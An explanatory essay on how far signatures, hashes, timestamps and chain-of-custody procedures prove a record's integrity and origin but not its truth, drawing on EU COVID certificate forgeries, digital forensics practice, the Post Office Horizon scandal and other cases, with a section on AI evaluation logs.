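# Integrity and Truth in Provenance Schemes for AI Outputs and Evaluation Records

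## What it means for a record to be intact, authentic and true

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, who has held it and what they changed. Museums keep such records for paintings, police forces for evidence and archives for government papers. Digital provenance schemes do the same for files, using cryptographic signatures, hidden watermarks, sealed logs and custody records. Developers now apply these schemes to AI-generated text, images and sound, and to the logs of the tests they run on AI systems. A successful check can show where a file came from or whether anyone has changed it, but not that its content is true.

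The European Union's COVID certificates show that a record can have a valid signature and false content. Each certificate was a QR code containing a person's vaccination, test or recovery status and a digital signature from a national issuer. Member states had issued more than 1.7 billion of them by the end of February 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). In October 2021 a code appeared online in the name of Adolf Hitler, with a birth date of 1 January 1900. Italy's official checking app accepted it, Threatpost (2021) reported, and so did Germany's. Another validly signed code was in the name of Mickey Mouse. The Commission said that, on the information then available, the signing keys were safe, although many people had assumed that one had been stolen. On the same information, it said that somebody with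 valid credentials for the national IT systems, or somebody misusing such credentials, had generated the certificates.

Forging a paper vaccination booklet was a more ordinary way to get the same result. German pharmacists made digital certificates by copying entries from customers' booklets, and nobody checked those entries for accuracy. Thomas Siebert of the security firm GData said in an interview that a forged booklet almost always led to a properly signed digital proof (Deuse, 2021, *Flaws found in EU digital vaccine pass*). The table uses the case of an honest pharmacist and a forged booklet to separate six properties that people tend to conflate when they call a record "verified".

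| Property | Meaning | The certificate from a forged booklet |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The record has not changed since a stated moment | Holds: nobody has edited the file since the server signed it |
| Origin | Which person, organisation, device or system produced or signed the record | Holds for the signing system; the pharmacy's name does not appear |
| Authenticity | The record is what it is claimed to be | Holds: it is a real certificate from the official system |
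| Reliability | The process behind the record tends to give correct results | Weak: nobody compared the entries with an independent source |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing from the set of records | Unknown: the holder may also have a positive test result |
| Veracity | What the record says about the world is true | Fails: no vaccination took place |

The Hitler certificate is harder to place on the third row. It came out of an official system, but presumably no health authority meant to issue it, so one can argue about whether it was authentic. The checking app accepted the certificate, but that doesn't settle the question.

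### Reliable records and authentic records

Archivists worked out much of this before digital signatures were common. Luciana Duranti's 1995 article *Reliability and Authenticity* defines a record as reliable when a user can treat it as the fact it stands for. A reliable certificate of citizenship, for example, can stand in for the fact that its holder is a citizen. Reliability comes from a complete form, usually with a date and a signature, and from control over the procedure for creating the record. A record is authentic when it is the document it is presented as, meaning that nobody has manipulated, substituted or falsified it since its completion.

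Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable as evidence of the facts it states. Duranti gives the example of an electronic message composed with no set form or procedure and later sealed or time-stamped. The message is now an authentic record, but it is no better as evidence of the facts than when it was written. Medieval practice also treated the two separately. Personal seals and safe storage could assure later readers that a deed was the original, but for proof of an obligation people relied on the notary or royal judge who had put the deed in writing. On this account, users of a record need to know that somebody competent made it in the regular course of work, soon after the facts, with a duty or a direct interest to get it right. Under a 2008 framework by Duranti and two colleagues, quoted by InterPARES Trust, the record's maker is solely responsible for its reliability,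 so an archive or signing service that handles the record later cannot supply it.

Duranti uses a third term, genuineness, for truthfulness. Its only link to the other two is that people may presume a reliable and authentic record is true. That presumption can be wrong. If a laboratory follows a strict procedure with a badly calibrated instrument, its records will be reliable in Duranti's sense but wrong. "Reliability" in the table requires more than good form and procedure, because somebody must also compare the results with the world. Standards Australia's *Information and documentation* (2017), which adopts ISO 15489-1, the main international standard on records management, also lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability as separate characteristics.

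The word "authentic" can mislead readers of technical writing because its meaning varies. Cryptographers mostly use it for origin and integrity together. Courts use "authentication" for showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. Some technical authors use "authentic" to mean truthful, and others drift towards that meaning without noticing. A security specialist quoted by Threatpost contrasted forged COVID passes with "authentic" ones, although both carried valid signatures, so no signature check could tell them apart.

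### What hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps establish

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, requires that it be computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. Suppose an archivist records a file's hash on Monday and computes it again on Friday. If the values match, the file is, for practical purposes, unchanged. This check depends on keeping the recorded hash safe, because anyone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match.

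A digital signature removes the need to guard a stored copy of a record's hash. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. In the usual design, the signer's software computes the hash H(m) of a message m and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. A verifier takes m, s and the public key, computes H(m) again and runs a mathematical test that s should pass only if it was produced with the private key for that hash. Passing the test shows only that someone or something with control of the private key signed these bytes. The signer may be the key's owner, an employee, a thief, or a server that signs whatever it receives.

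The test also doesn't establish who owns the key. As NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Certificates address this problem. A certification authority, a trusted party, signs a statement tying a public key to a named owner. A verifier may infer from a valid certificate that the authority vouched for this tie, but that assurance is only as reliable as the authority's identity check. The authority should also make applicants prove that they hold the matching private key. Otherwise an impostor could register somebody else's public key and then claim to have signed that person's messages.

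NIST and the web consortium W3C use the word "validation" differently. For NIST it means the mathematical test plus assurances of this kind about the key and its owner. In *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, W3C's standard for signed digital credentials, Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025) call the check on the issuer's statement "verification". They use "validation" for the user's own decision about whether the claims are good enough to rely on. They write that verifying claims does not imply any evaluation of whether they are true, and the standard does not specify how users should validate the claims.

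An authority can withdraw a certificate by revoking it, for example after a key leaks. If a verifier checks and finds no revocation, the authority had not withdrawn the certificate when it last published its revocations, but the key may still have been stolen. How much revocation can fix depends on what went wrong. Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it*, a blog post written while the cause was still unclear, considers two possibilities. If an intruder misused the issuing system but never had the key, the issuer can compare the certificates it signed with its records of real vaccinations and revoke the bad ones individually. This requires complete records and apps that can handle a list of revoked certificates, and the EU system did not appear to have a mechanism for it. If the intruder copied the key, they can make unlimited certificates with any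 content and any date. The issuer then has to revoke the key, which also invalidates every legitimate certificate signed with it.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies a protocol for trusted timestamps in which a user sends the hash of some data to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The authority never sees the data, must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and leaves the requester's identity out of the token. The token therefore shows only that the data existed before the stated time, within the accuracy of the clock. The data may be years older, and the events it describes may never have happened. But if a timestamp shows that a signature was made before the signer's certificate was revoked, a verifier can keep relying on that signature, even though the same applies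 to a signature that a thief made with a stolen key before the revocation.

All of these inferences also assume that nobody can forge a signature without the key, which is now somewhat in doubt for some widely used algorithms. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three US agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), they named no broken algorithm, and neither did the AI companies in a later statement. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signature systems use, are probably broken or much weaker than believed, but this has not been confirmed. *What do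 we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) notes that an algorithm's absence from the agency's recommended list does not in itself mean that it is insecure. If Valsorda is right, a valid signature from one of those curves would be weaker evidence that the key's holder made it, unless a timestamp secured by a sound algorithm shows that the signature predates the attack.

### From the event to the screen

A record usually passes through six stages: an event, an observation of it, the making of the record, sealing, storage and presentation. For a German vaccination pass, a doctor gives the injection and notes it in the booklet, and a pharmacist types the entries into a portal. A server signs them, the traveller stores the signed pass on a phone, and an official looks at the screen.

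GData's researchers, as Deuse describes their work, found faults at both ends of this path. Blank booklets and doctors' stamps were for sale online, so a record could exist without either the event or the observation. One pharmacy entered the date of the first dose for the second dose as well, and the system accepted it. The digital version left out the vaccine's batch number, the place and the name of the person who gave the dose, details that would have helped anyone trying to trace an error later. At the far end, a German app displayed a home-made certificate for the microbiologist Robert Koch, born in 1843 and supposedly vaccinated in 1890, because its display function did not check the signature. Checking the signature could have stopped this last fault, but none of the others.

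A seal protects a record only from the moment it is applied, so sealing earlier helps. A camera can sign a picture at capture, as the C2PA standard for media files allows, and test software can sign an AI model's answers as they arrive. This shortens the unprotected period but does not remove it, since somebody may have pointed the camera at a screen or loaded the wrong model. A forensic chain of custody, which documents each holder of an item, has the same limit because it starts when somebody collects the item. Even when every record in a set is sealed, the seals do not show whether somebody chose to leave other records unsealed.

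### How much a perfect seal helps

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records are false when made, and somebody later alters 20 others so that they become false too. Without a seal, a user who picks a record at random has a 7% chance of getting a false one.

If every record had a perfect seal from the moment it was made, the check would expose all 20 altered records and the user would throw them out. Of the remaining 980, 50 (5.1%) would still be false. In general, if a share *f* of records is false at creation and a further share *a* becomes false through alteration, a perfect seal reduces the false share from *f* + *a* to *f* / (1 − *a*). Stronger cryptography cannot reduce it further, because the 50 original errors have valid seals. Halving the errors at creation would lower the false share more, even with no seal, because 25 original errors and 20 alterations make 45 false records in 1,000, or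 4.5%.

The seal helps here as long as users otherwise behave as they did before. Suppose they used to check records themselves, say by telephoning the clinic, and caught 60% of false records of either kind without rejecting any true ones. They would have accepted 958 records, 28 of them (2.9%) false. If they kept making these checks after the seal was introduced, they would accept 950 records, 20 of them (2.1%) false. If they instead took the seal as proof of truth and stopped telephoning, they would accept 980 records, 50 of them (5.1%) false, even though the scheme worked perfectly. Replacing their own checks with the seal leaves users worse off if those checks catch more than two in seven false records, about 29%.

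Forgers can adapt as well. Altering a signed COVID certificate was pointless, so according to the Commission, forgers instead got false entries signed through the issuing systems. Educated Guesswork noted online offers of a fake pass for 300 euros. If the people behind the 20 alterations instead enter false information before the records are sealed, all 1,000 records pass the check and 70 of them are false. This brings the rate back to 7.0% after users have stopped phoning the clinic.

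## How a forensic chain of custody is kept

The chain of custody for a computer or phone starts only when investigators find it, usually after the events that interest them. The other side in a trial can attack digital evidence in four ways. It can argue that the item in court is not the one the police seized (substitution), that material from elsewhere got into it (contamination), that somebody changed its contents (alteration), or that part of it is missing (loss).

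ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), divides the handling of digital evidence into four processes. Identification means searching for potential evidence, recognising it and documenting it. Collection means gathering the physical items, acquisition means copying the data, and preservation means keeping the evidence intact. The standard does not cover analysis or how much weight a court should give the evidence. According to IsecT's guide *ISO/IEC 27037* (2026), the 2012 edition is still current. BSI, the British standards body, lists its identical edition as current but under review.

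Two American bodies give more practical advice. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) is for organisations that investigate incidents on their own computers. Its first stage, "collection", covers everything up to and including the copying, and is followed by examination, analysis and reporting. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of forensic experts, revises its guidance more often, and its current editions on computers and phones date from August 2025.

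### From the search to the evidence room

Suppose police officers search an office in a fraud case and find a laptop and a phone. They photograph both in place and write down the serial numbers, any damage, the time on each display and whether each device is on or locked. NIST recommends that one person at the scene, the evidence custodian, do all of this and record every action that anyone takes. If the defence later claims that the police swapped the laptop for another, the police can compare the laptop in court with the photographs and the recorded serial number. The chain covers only items that somebody recognised as evidence, so it cannot show whether the officers missed something else, such as a memory card in a drawer.

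An officer then puts each device in its own unused container, to keep traces from one item off another, and closes it with two seals. The *Evidence Management Steering Committee Report* (2025), by a NIST/NIJ committee of US practitioners, describes both seals. Strong tape or a heat seal keeps the container shut. A strip of fragile tape over the flap tears if anyone opens it, and the officer signs and dates the strip so that the writing runs onto the container. An intact strip is good evidence that nobody has opened the container since. It doesn't show what happened to the device before it was sealed, and the officer who signed the first strip could open the container and sign a second one.

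The phone also needs a Faraday bag to block radio signals, which could let its owner erase it remotely or bring in new data. The bag does not stop changes inside the phone, and only prompt copying protects against the data loss they cause. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Evidence Collection & Preservation Handling and Acquisition* (2025) warns that phones keep some data only for a limited time, so a delay can lose it even if the phone is isolated or off. Some phones also restart by themselves, which can make data harder to recover. Forensic Magazine's *Data Preservation on Mobile Devices* explains that forensic tools may be able to get significant data from a locked phone if somebody has unlocked it since it was last switched on.

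People record each handover of evidence on a custody form. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition* calls for at least the item's unique identifier, the names of the giver and the receiver, the date and time, and the purpose. The NIST/NIJ Evidence Management Steering Committee also recommends recording where the item is stored and when anyone opens or closes the package. In the committee's 2021 survey of 1,443 evidence handlers, 96% said that their organisation tracked the chain of custody, but only 66% said that it recorded why an item moved. More than half of those whose organisation did no tracking worked for courts, where much of the evidence ends up. People can use a complete form to answer the objection that someone could have swapped or altered a laptop during a weekend when it was unaccounted for. However, a signed entry shows only what the people who signed it agreed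 to write down.

### The image and the first hash

Examiners avoid working on the original disk because starting the laptop changes files on it. They copy the disk through a write blocker, a device or program that lets a computer read from a disk but not write to it. Examiners can then answer a claim that they altered the disk while copying it. A write blocker cannot undo earlier changes, such as those made when an officer switched the laptop on at the scene.

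The examiner then makes a forensic image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted material and unused space. In one laboratory's instructions, the *Technical Procedure for Evidence Acquisition in Computer Forensic Examinations* (2019), the examiner first copies a control disk to check the equipment. Next, they connect the evidence disk through the write blocker, compute its hash, make the image and check that the image has the same hash. The examiner returns the original to sealed storage and analyses a second copy, so that the first image is still available if a mistake damages the second.

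Guidance differs on whether examiners should wipe the destination disk before copying evidence to it, to rule out contamination. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) requires wiping, while SWGDE considers it generally unnecessary. SWGDE's view seems right for an image file, since old data elsewhere on the disk is not part of the file and doesn't affect its hash. If the examiner clones the evidence directly onto another disk, old data could mix with the evidence, and SWGDE also recommends wiping in that case.

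A matching hash shows that the image agrees with what the copying tool read, but the tool may not have read everything. SWGDE mentions damaged sectors and areas that a disk's settings can hide from ordinary software. If the tool skips the same area both times, the two hashes will still match, so the examiner cannot use the match to rebut a claim that data is missing. If the laptop is running and encrypted, switching it off may make the data inaccessible, so the examiner may have to copy it while it runs. Its contents then change during the copying, an effect that examiners call smear. The resulting image can have a valid hash but combine one part from 14:00 with another from 14:20, showing a state that the laptop was never in.

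Phones are harder still because, as SWGDE notes, no write blocker exists for them. The examiner's tool has to communicate with the phone to extract data, and the examiner may even have to install software on it. Two extractions from the same phone can have different hashes, so the hash identifies the extracted file, and nobody can confirm it by repeating the extraction. The examiner has to account in the notes for the changes the extraction caused.

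### What a later match proves

Suppose the police seize a laptop on Monday, an examiner computes the first hash of its data on Thursday, and the trial is a year later. The laboratory computes the hash again before the analysis and before the trial. If the hash before the trial matches the first one, the data is the same as it was on Thursday. If the hash matched before the analysis but not before the trial, the data changed between those two checks.

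None of this covers the time before Thursday. From Monday until then, only the seal and the custody form protected the laptop, and before Monday nothing did. If an officer had copied an incriminating spreadsheet onto the laptop on Tuesday, the image would contain it and every later check would still succeed. An expert might notice odd file dates, but the hash would not reveal the addition.

Guttman and colleagues list four weaknesses in the chain. The evidence could change before the first hash, or it could change by accident. Somebody could replace both the image and its stored hash, or use the weaknesses of MD5 or SHA-1, two older hash functions, to prepare two versions of the evidence with the same hash. Guttman and colleagues advise hashing as close to collection as possible and keeping the hash out of the examiner's control, for instance by emailing it to somebody with no access to the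 evidence. The June 2025 draft of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection* recommends using several hash functions to guard against two versions with the same hash.

Emailing the hash stops the examiner from quietly changing the disk image afterwards, but not from changing the disk before imaging it. A second person in the room makes that harder, though the court then has to trust that the two did not collude. Storing hashes on a blockchain, which Guttman and colleagues consider too much overhead for most evidence units, would not help either, because it would also preserve the hash of an image that contains a planted spreadsheet. Somebody always handles the device before a hash exists, and the record of that period is largely their own account, so their honesty remains an assumption.

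A single faulty bit changes the whole hash, so a failed match does not prove tampering. The laboratory can turn to a backup, or to block hashes, each of which covers one piece of the image. If a one-terabyte image has a hash for every gigabyte, one bad bit puts one block in doubt and leaves the other 999 verified. Such faults become more likely as storage media age. Guttman and colleagues give cautious limits for how long unpowered media should sit before somebody copies the data: less than a year for solid-state drives, less than two for hard disks and 20 for tape.

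### Checking that the method gives right answers

Custody controls help a court decide whether it has the data that the police seized. An examiner can still draw a wrong conclusion from that data. For example, if a tool applies the wrong time zone to a set of messages, every timestamp can be two hours out even though the forensic image is intact and its hash matches at every check. Laboratories guard against such errors by validating their methods, which means testing them on material with known answers.

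*Computer Performance Verification* (2018), the companion to the laboratory procedure above, requires such a check before casework, using control media with a known hash. If the tool's copy has a different hash, something is wrong with the equipment. This tests copying, and a laboratory needs other test data to find out whether the tool reads messages correctly. NIST (2022) reported that most of more than 250 widely used forensic tools could do their job with only minor anomalies. But nobody can test every combination of tool and device. CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, points out that the traces software leaves can change meaning between versions. A tool that passed its test last year may therefore misread data from this year's version of an app.

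SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* warns that error rates can mislead in digital and multimedia forensics, although a known rate would help a court weigh a result. One reason they can mislead is that software errors tend to be systematic. Suppose a bug makes a tool give wrong results for every phone with one version of a messaging app, but for no others. If 2 of 100 test phones have that version, the test gives an error rate of 2%, even though the tool is always wrong on phones with that version. ASTM (2018), a standards body, recommends looking for possible sources of error and reducing them with trained staff and validated methods. Its guide covers only errors directly related to the use of tools.

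Laboratories can also seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories. ISO/IEC 27037 still refers to the 2005 edition, which a 2017 edition has replaced. For accreditation, an outside body checks, among other things, whether the laboratory validates its methods, maintains its equipment and trains its staff. In a proficiency test, an examiner analyses a device with known contents, and somebody compares the report with those contents. Accreditation and proficiency tests are both reasons to trust a laboratory's usual work, but neither checks its result in the fraud case.

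Independent re-examination does check that result, and good custody makes it possible. The defence's expert can use the hash to confirm that they have the same image, then analyse it again. They should use a different tool, because the same faulty tool would give both experts the same wrong time. Examiners can also disagree without either having made an error. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that there are often several ways to search, so two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information.

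### The same steps for an AI evaluation record

An AI evaluation log records the prompts, responses, settings and scores from a test of a model. The test produces the log, so it is not extracted from a seized object. The nearest parallel in forensic guidance is data that a cloud provider hands over under a subpoena. In its draft (the final edition followed in November 2025), SWGDE observes that people without forensic training often collect such data, and recommends hashing the original delivery as a baseline. An auditor who receives a log from an AI developer can also hash it on receipt, but that hash cannot show what happened to the log while it was on the developer's servers.

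| | Disk seized by police | Developer tests its own model | Outside evaluator tests the model through the developer's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the record? | Police or a laboratory | Staff of the company whose model is under test | The evaluator, from responses that the developer's servers send |
| When does somebody first hash it? | At imaging, perhaps days after seizure | Whenever the developer chooses, possibly after seeing the scores | As responses arrive, if the evaluator's software does this |
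| Who holds it? | The evidence unit, ideally with the hash elsewhere | The developer, unless it sends the log or its hash to an outsider | The evaluator; the developer may keep its own copy |
| What remains on trust? | Everything before imaging | That the log matches the run, and that no relevant run is missing | Which model produced the responses |

Identification is the weakest step when a developer tests its own model, because the developer decides which of its runs to present, whereas police look for evidence that a suspect may want to hide. Repeating the test cannot replace a lost or doubtful log, since many models give different answers to the same prompt. The new log will usually have a different hash even if nobody has done anything wrong, as with a second extraction from a phone. An auditor therefore depends heavily on the first hash, which is most useful if the test software computes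 it as the responses arrive and immediately sends it to somebody outside the company.

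## Well-kept evidence that was false

Good custody preserves whatever is in a record, including mistakes and forgeries. In each of the four cases below, people went to prison, or were held there awaiting trial, because of records whose custody looked sound. The British Post Office case is the best documented, since a High Court trial and a public inquiry examined both the computer system and the evidence taken from it.

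### How Horizon kept a branch's accounts

The Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, who work under contract. From 2000 they did their accounts on a computer system called Horizon. ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu, designed and ran the system. About 550 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judge, Fraser (2019), explained how Horizon worked and where it went wrong.

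A branch's accounts ran in trading periods of four or five weeks. Horizon started from the cash and stock in the branch, recorded every sale, payment and delivery, and calculated what should be there at the end. The subpostmaster then counted the cash. If Horizon's figure was £30,000 and the drawer held £28,000, the branch had a shortfall of £2,000, and the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. A wrong entry could therefore create a debt even when no money was missing.

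Subpostmasters also had no way to dispute a figure on the screen. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office account, testified that the Post Office had decided against a dispute button. A subpostmaster had to accept the figure and then telephone a helpline, so the system could record a sum as accepted while the subpostmaster was disputing it.

Fraser found numerous bugs, and even the Post Office's expert accepted 11. Mr Latif, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, moved £2,000 between two terminals in the normal way, and the money vanished from the accounts. Another fault, the Dalmellington bug, went undiscovered for five years. If a screen failed to close after a delivery of cash and the user pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded the delivery twice. At the branch that gave the bug its name, this caused a £24,000 discrepancy. Fujitsu's staff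 knew about some faults long before the Post Office's customers or the courts did. In February 2006, one support specialist wrote that a problem had been around for years and affected several sites most weeks.

Fujitsu could also change a branch's accounts from outside. About 30 people in its support centre could add transactions, usually to repair a fault. In the first version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, they could do this under the number of a counter in use at the branch. If the subpostmaster was logged on, the software attached that person's user ID to the entry, and anyone reading the ordinary records would think the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu staff often added a label showing that an entry was a repair, but they could put it in a part of the data that subpostmasters never saw. Godeseth himself learned only weeks before the 2019 trial that an inserted entry could carry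 a branch's own counter number.

### What the audit store's seal covered

Fujitsu kept a separate audit store, which was supposed to hold an unalterable copy of every transaction. In the first version of Horizon, the counter wrote each transaction as a message in the branch's database. Software copied the message to Fujitsu's data centres, where another program put it into an audit file. The Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins (2009) calls the data in this trail "sealed" in *Horizon Data Integrity*, a description he wrote for the Post Office.

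The seal was a checksum, a short value that works like a hash. Patterson (2023), in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, quotes Fujitsu's 2001 explanation of it. The system computed the checksum as it wrote the data to tape, kept it in a different database and checked it when an analyst retrieved the data. Fujitsu said this proved the "validity" of the data, but a match showed only that the data had not changed since it went onto the tape. If the counter had already recorded a sale wrongly, or a Fujitsu engineer had already added an entry under the subpostmaster's ID, the checksum would still match.

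The seal also could not cover a message that never arrived. In late 2007 a branch reported an odd gain in its accounts, which Fujitsu traced to someone balancing the accounts in the evening while an automatic end-of-day job was running. The job could lock the database. After ten seconds the software discarded the new messages, but the screen showed the operation as complete. Fujitsu later examined the event logs for 195 requests for audit data and found 27 suspicious instances. It concluded that none of them had affected a branch's transactions or balancing, so the fault probably explains few of the disputed shortfalls, but it does show that an audit trail could look complete and still have missing messages.

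Protection also ended when an analyst took data out of the store. The Post Office received spreadsheets of selected fields, known as ARQ data after the "audit record queries" that it sent to Fujitsu. In 2003 an analyst retrieved a month of data for the Forest Gate branch at once, which overloaded the server, and the server dropped 11,135 entries, although the sealed originals remained intact. She supplied the spreadsheet and signed a witness statement about it. The gap was discovered the following year, when she was unavailable for the trial and a colleague extracted the data again.

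In 2010 a new retrieval program had the opposite fault and left duplicate transactions in about a third of the spreadsheets. Both tape copies of the audit data for several days in August 2000 were unreadable, and a courier lost one of the tapes while taking it to be examined. Fujitsu eventually found other sources for all but about a day of the missing data and paid the Post Office £150,000 to settle the matter.

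Horizon Online, which replaced the first version in 2010, had stronger protection. According to Fujitsu's *Database Security in Horizon Online* (2017), each counter signed its auditable messages with a private key and numbered them in sequence, so a missing message would leave a visible gap. Messages were therefore sealed at the counter itself, earlier than in the first version. But the Dalmellington bug was a fault in Horizon Online, and a counter that recorded one delivery of cash four times would have sent four properly signed messages with consecutive numbers.

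### What the courts were told

Fujitsu's staff supplied witness statements with much of the audit data. Penelope Thomas, a security analyst there, wrote in *Penelope Anne Thomas' Witness Statement* that the archive showed where and when each transaction happened and "who caused it to happen". This was too strong, given what Fujitsu's engineers could do remotely. The archive showed which user ID the software had attached to a transaction, not who had caused it. A later *Draft witness statement for Penelope Anne Thomas* described the integrity of the audit data as "guaranteed at all times" from gathering to despatch. That covers only Fujitsu's handling of data it had already received, but a jury could easily have taken it as a guarantee of the accounts.

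In January 2009 the Post Office had a chance to tell courts about the fault that discarded messages, when Fujitsu drafted two paragraphs on it for its standard statement. After consulting the head of the Post Office's criminal law team, a casework manager asked for "Business As Usual", without the two paragraphs. According to Patterson, Fujitsu left the fault out of the revised statement after its own checks found no affected accounts.

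Something similar happened in the prosecution of Seema Misra, who ran the West Byfleet branch in Surrey. Some of the audit data in her case contained duplicates. In July 2010 Jenkins signed an additional statement explaining that the records had been duplicated when they were copied for audit, and that the transactions at the counter had not been affected. A Post Office security adviser welcomed this as confirmation that the problem had no effect on Horizon's accuracy. But the explanation covered only one fault in the audit copy and could not show that the counter had recorded the right transactions. A jury convicted Misra of theft that autumn.

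Fujitsu was still using much the same wording nine years later. Andy Dunks, another of its security analysts, stated at the 2019 trial that the system had worked properly at all material times or, if not, that the fault had not affected the information in it. Under cross-examination he said of his team, "We don't control what's in the data." Fraser called the passage "meaningless assertion" and found that Dunks could not have known whether it was true.

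These assurances mattered more because English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's fault logs, which subpostmasters could not see.

### How the errors came out

The audit store could also help the defence. In October 2012 the Post Office's management data indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He paid the Post Office that sum but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. When Jenkins consulted the audit data, it showed that the subpostmaster was right. Fraser called audit data the best evidence available of what had happened on Horizon, and saw no good reason for the Post Office to be reluctant to consult it in serious disputes. Fujitsu charged for requests above a yearly allowance, which may have deterred the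 Post Office.

That judgment was that the audit data was better than the Post Office's other records, some of which contractors could alter without proper controls. It doesn't mean the audit data recorded everything that happened in the branch. When asked whether the ARQ data would have let a subpostmaster tell if Horizon was working correctly, Fujitsu said in Patterson's statement that it could not confirm that the data was sufficient on its own.

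Evidence from outside the sealed store finally exposed the system's faults. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that staff could insert transactions remotely, which forced current employees to correct their own statements. The court then saw thousands of internal fault reports that Fujitsu's engineers had written without expecting a court to read them. Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon was not robust and that the robustness of Horizon Online, as it ran until 2017, was questionable.

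A later case shows that detecting false evidence can depend on a single independent document. According to evidence from the Fujitsu developer Gerald Barnes, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post office asked Fujitsu in 2023 for 2008 audit data from the Apex Corner branch, whose former subpostmaster was appealing. The spreadsheet of that data omitted transactions that the subpostmaster had reported missing in March 2008 and that Fujitsu had restored remotely a month later. According to The Independent, Barnes thought it "highly likely" that nobody would have noticed the omission if the subpostmaster had not given the court a separate report on giro cheques.

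Accounts differ somewhat on where the records became false. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adopts an analysis by the law professor Daniel Seng, who blames software defects in the transmission of transactions from the counters to the central systems. This fits some of the faults, such as messages that never reached the data centre, but it fits the Dalmellington bug less well, because the counter recorded the extra deliveries before it sent anything.

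Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the others on 24 May 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covered the harm people suffered and their compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

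The 2024 Act does not cover Capture, an accounting program that some branches ran on their own computers in the 1990s, before Horizon. In 2024, a government-commissioned review by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture, too, could well have created shortfalls. The following year, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, decided for the first time to refer a Capture conviction to the Court of Appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported that the Post Office was still objecting to a Capture appeal in June 2026. An influential group told the Post Office that there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

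### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. Police officers brought in suspected drugs in labelled bags, an evidence officer logged them, and a chemist signed for the samples, tested them and certified the result. The paperwork recorded an ordinary chain of custody, but the chemist who held the evidence also produced the findings, and Dookhan often made hers up.

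Dookhan later admitted to "dry labbing", or identifying some samples by looking at them and recording tests she had not done. The laboratory had a second chemist confirm results with an instrument. Dookhan sometimes got around this check by adding a known drug to a sample that had come back negative, so that the second chemist would get a correct reading from a contaminated sample.

This kind of fraud also undermines independent re-examination, which would normally catch a false result. An honest laboratory can find an invented result by testing what is left of the untouched sample, but if the chemist has added cocaine to the sample, the second test will find cocaine too. Even if the bag number, seal and signatures are all in order, they would not help the defendant.

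Dookhan's fraud came to light partly through the custody log. In June 2011 an evidence officer noticed that she had taken samples from the evidence room without signing for them. She had taken 90 this way and filled in the log afterwards with a colleague's initials. Her managers took her off testing but did not uncover the wider fraud. Colleagues had also wondered how she got through so many more samples than anyone else. She confessed to the wider fraud only in August 2012, when state police detectives questioned her, and pleaded guilty the next year.

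Nobody could work out which of her results were false. Many of the samples probably did contain drugs, but her records could no longer prove it for any particular defendant. In April 2017 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts dismissed 21,587 drug cases that depended on her work, after prosecutors said they would try to keep only a few hundred.

### The Sledgehammer documents

In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper *Taraf* published what it described as military plans for a coup, codenamed Sledgehammer. An anonymous source had given its reporter papers, tapes and CDs, which the newspaper passed to prosecutors. The most incriminating documents were Word files on the CDs, whose dates indicated that officers had written them in 2002 and 2003. In September 2012 a court convicted more than 300 serving and retired officers.

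Experts for the prosecution examined the discs for signs of tampering. They found that someone had apparently written the main CD in a single session in 2003 and added nothing later. That finding relied on the dates on the disc, which came from the clock of the computer that wrote it. Anyone can produce a CD dated 2003 by setting the computer's clock back before burning it. The prosecutors' custody of the discs began in 2010, so it could not establish when the CD was written.

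The defence examined the files' contents as well as their dates. Some files contained references to Calibri, a typeface that Microsoft first shipped to the public with Office 2007, and to document formats from the same release. Arsenal Consulting, an American digital forensics firm working for the defence, concluded that the files were forgeries. The text also contained anachronisms, such as company names that were adopted only years after 2003.

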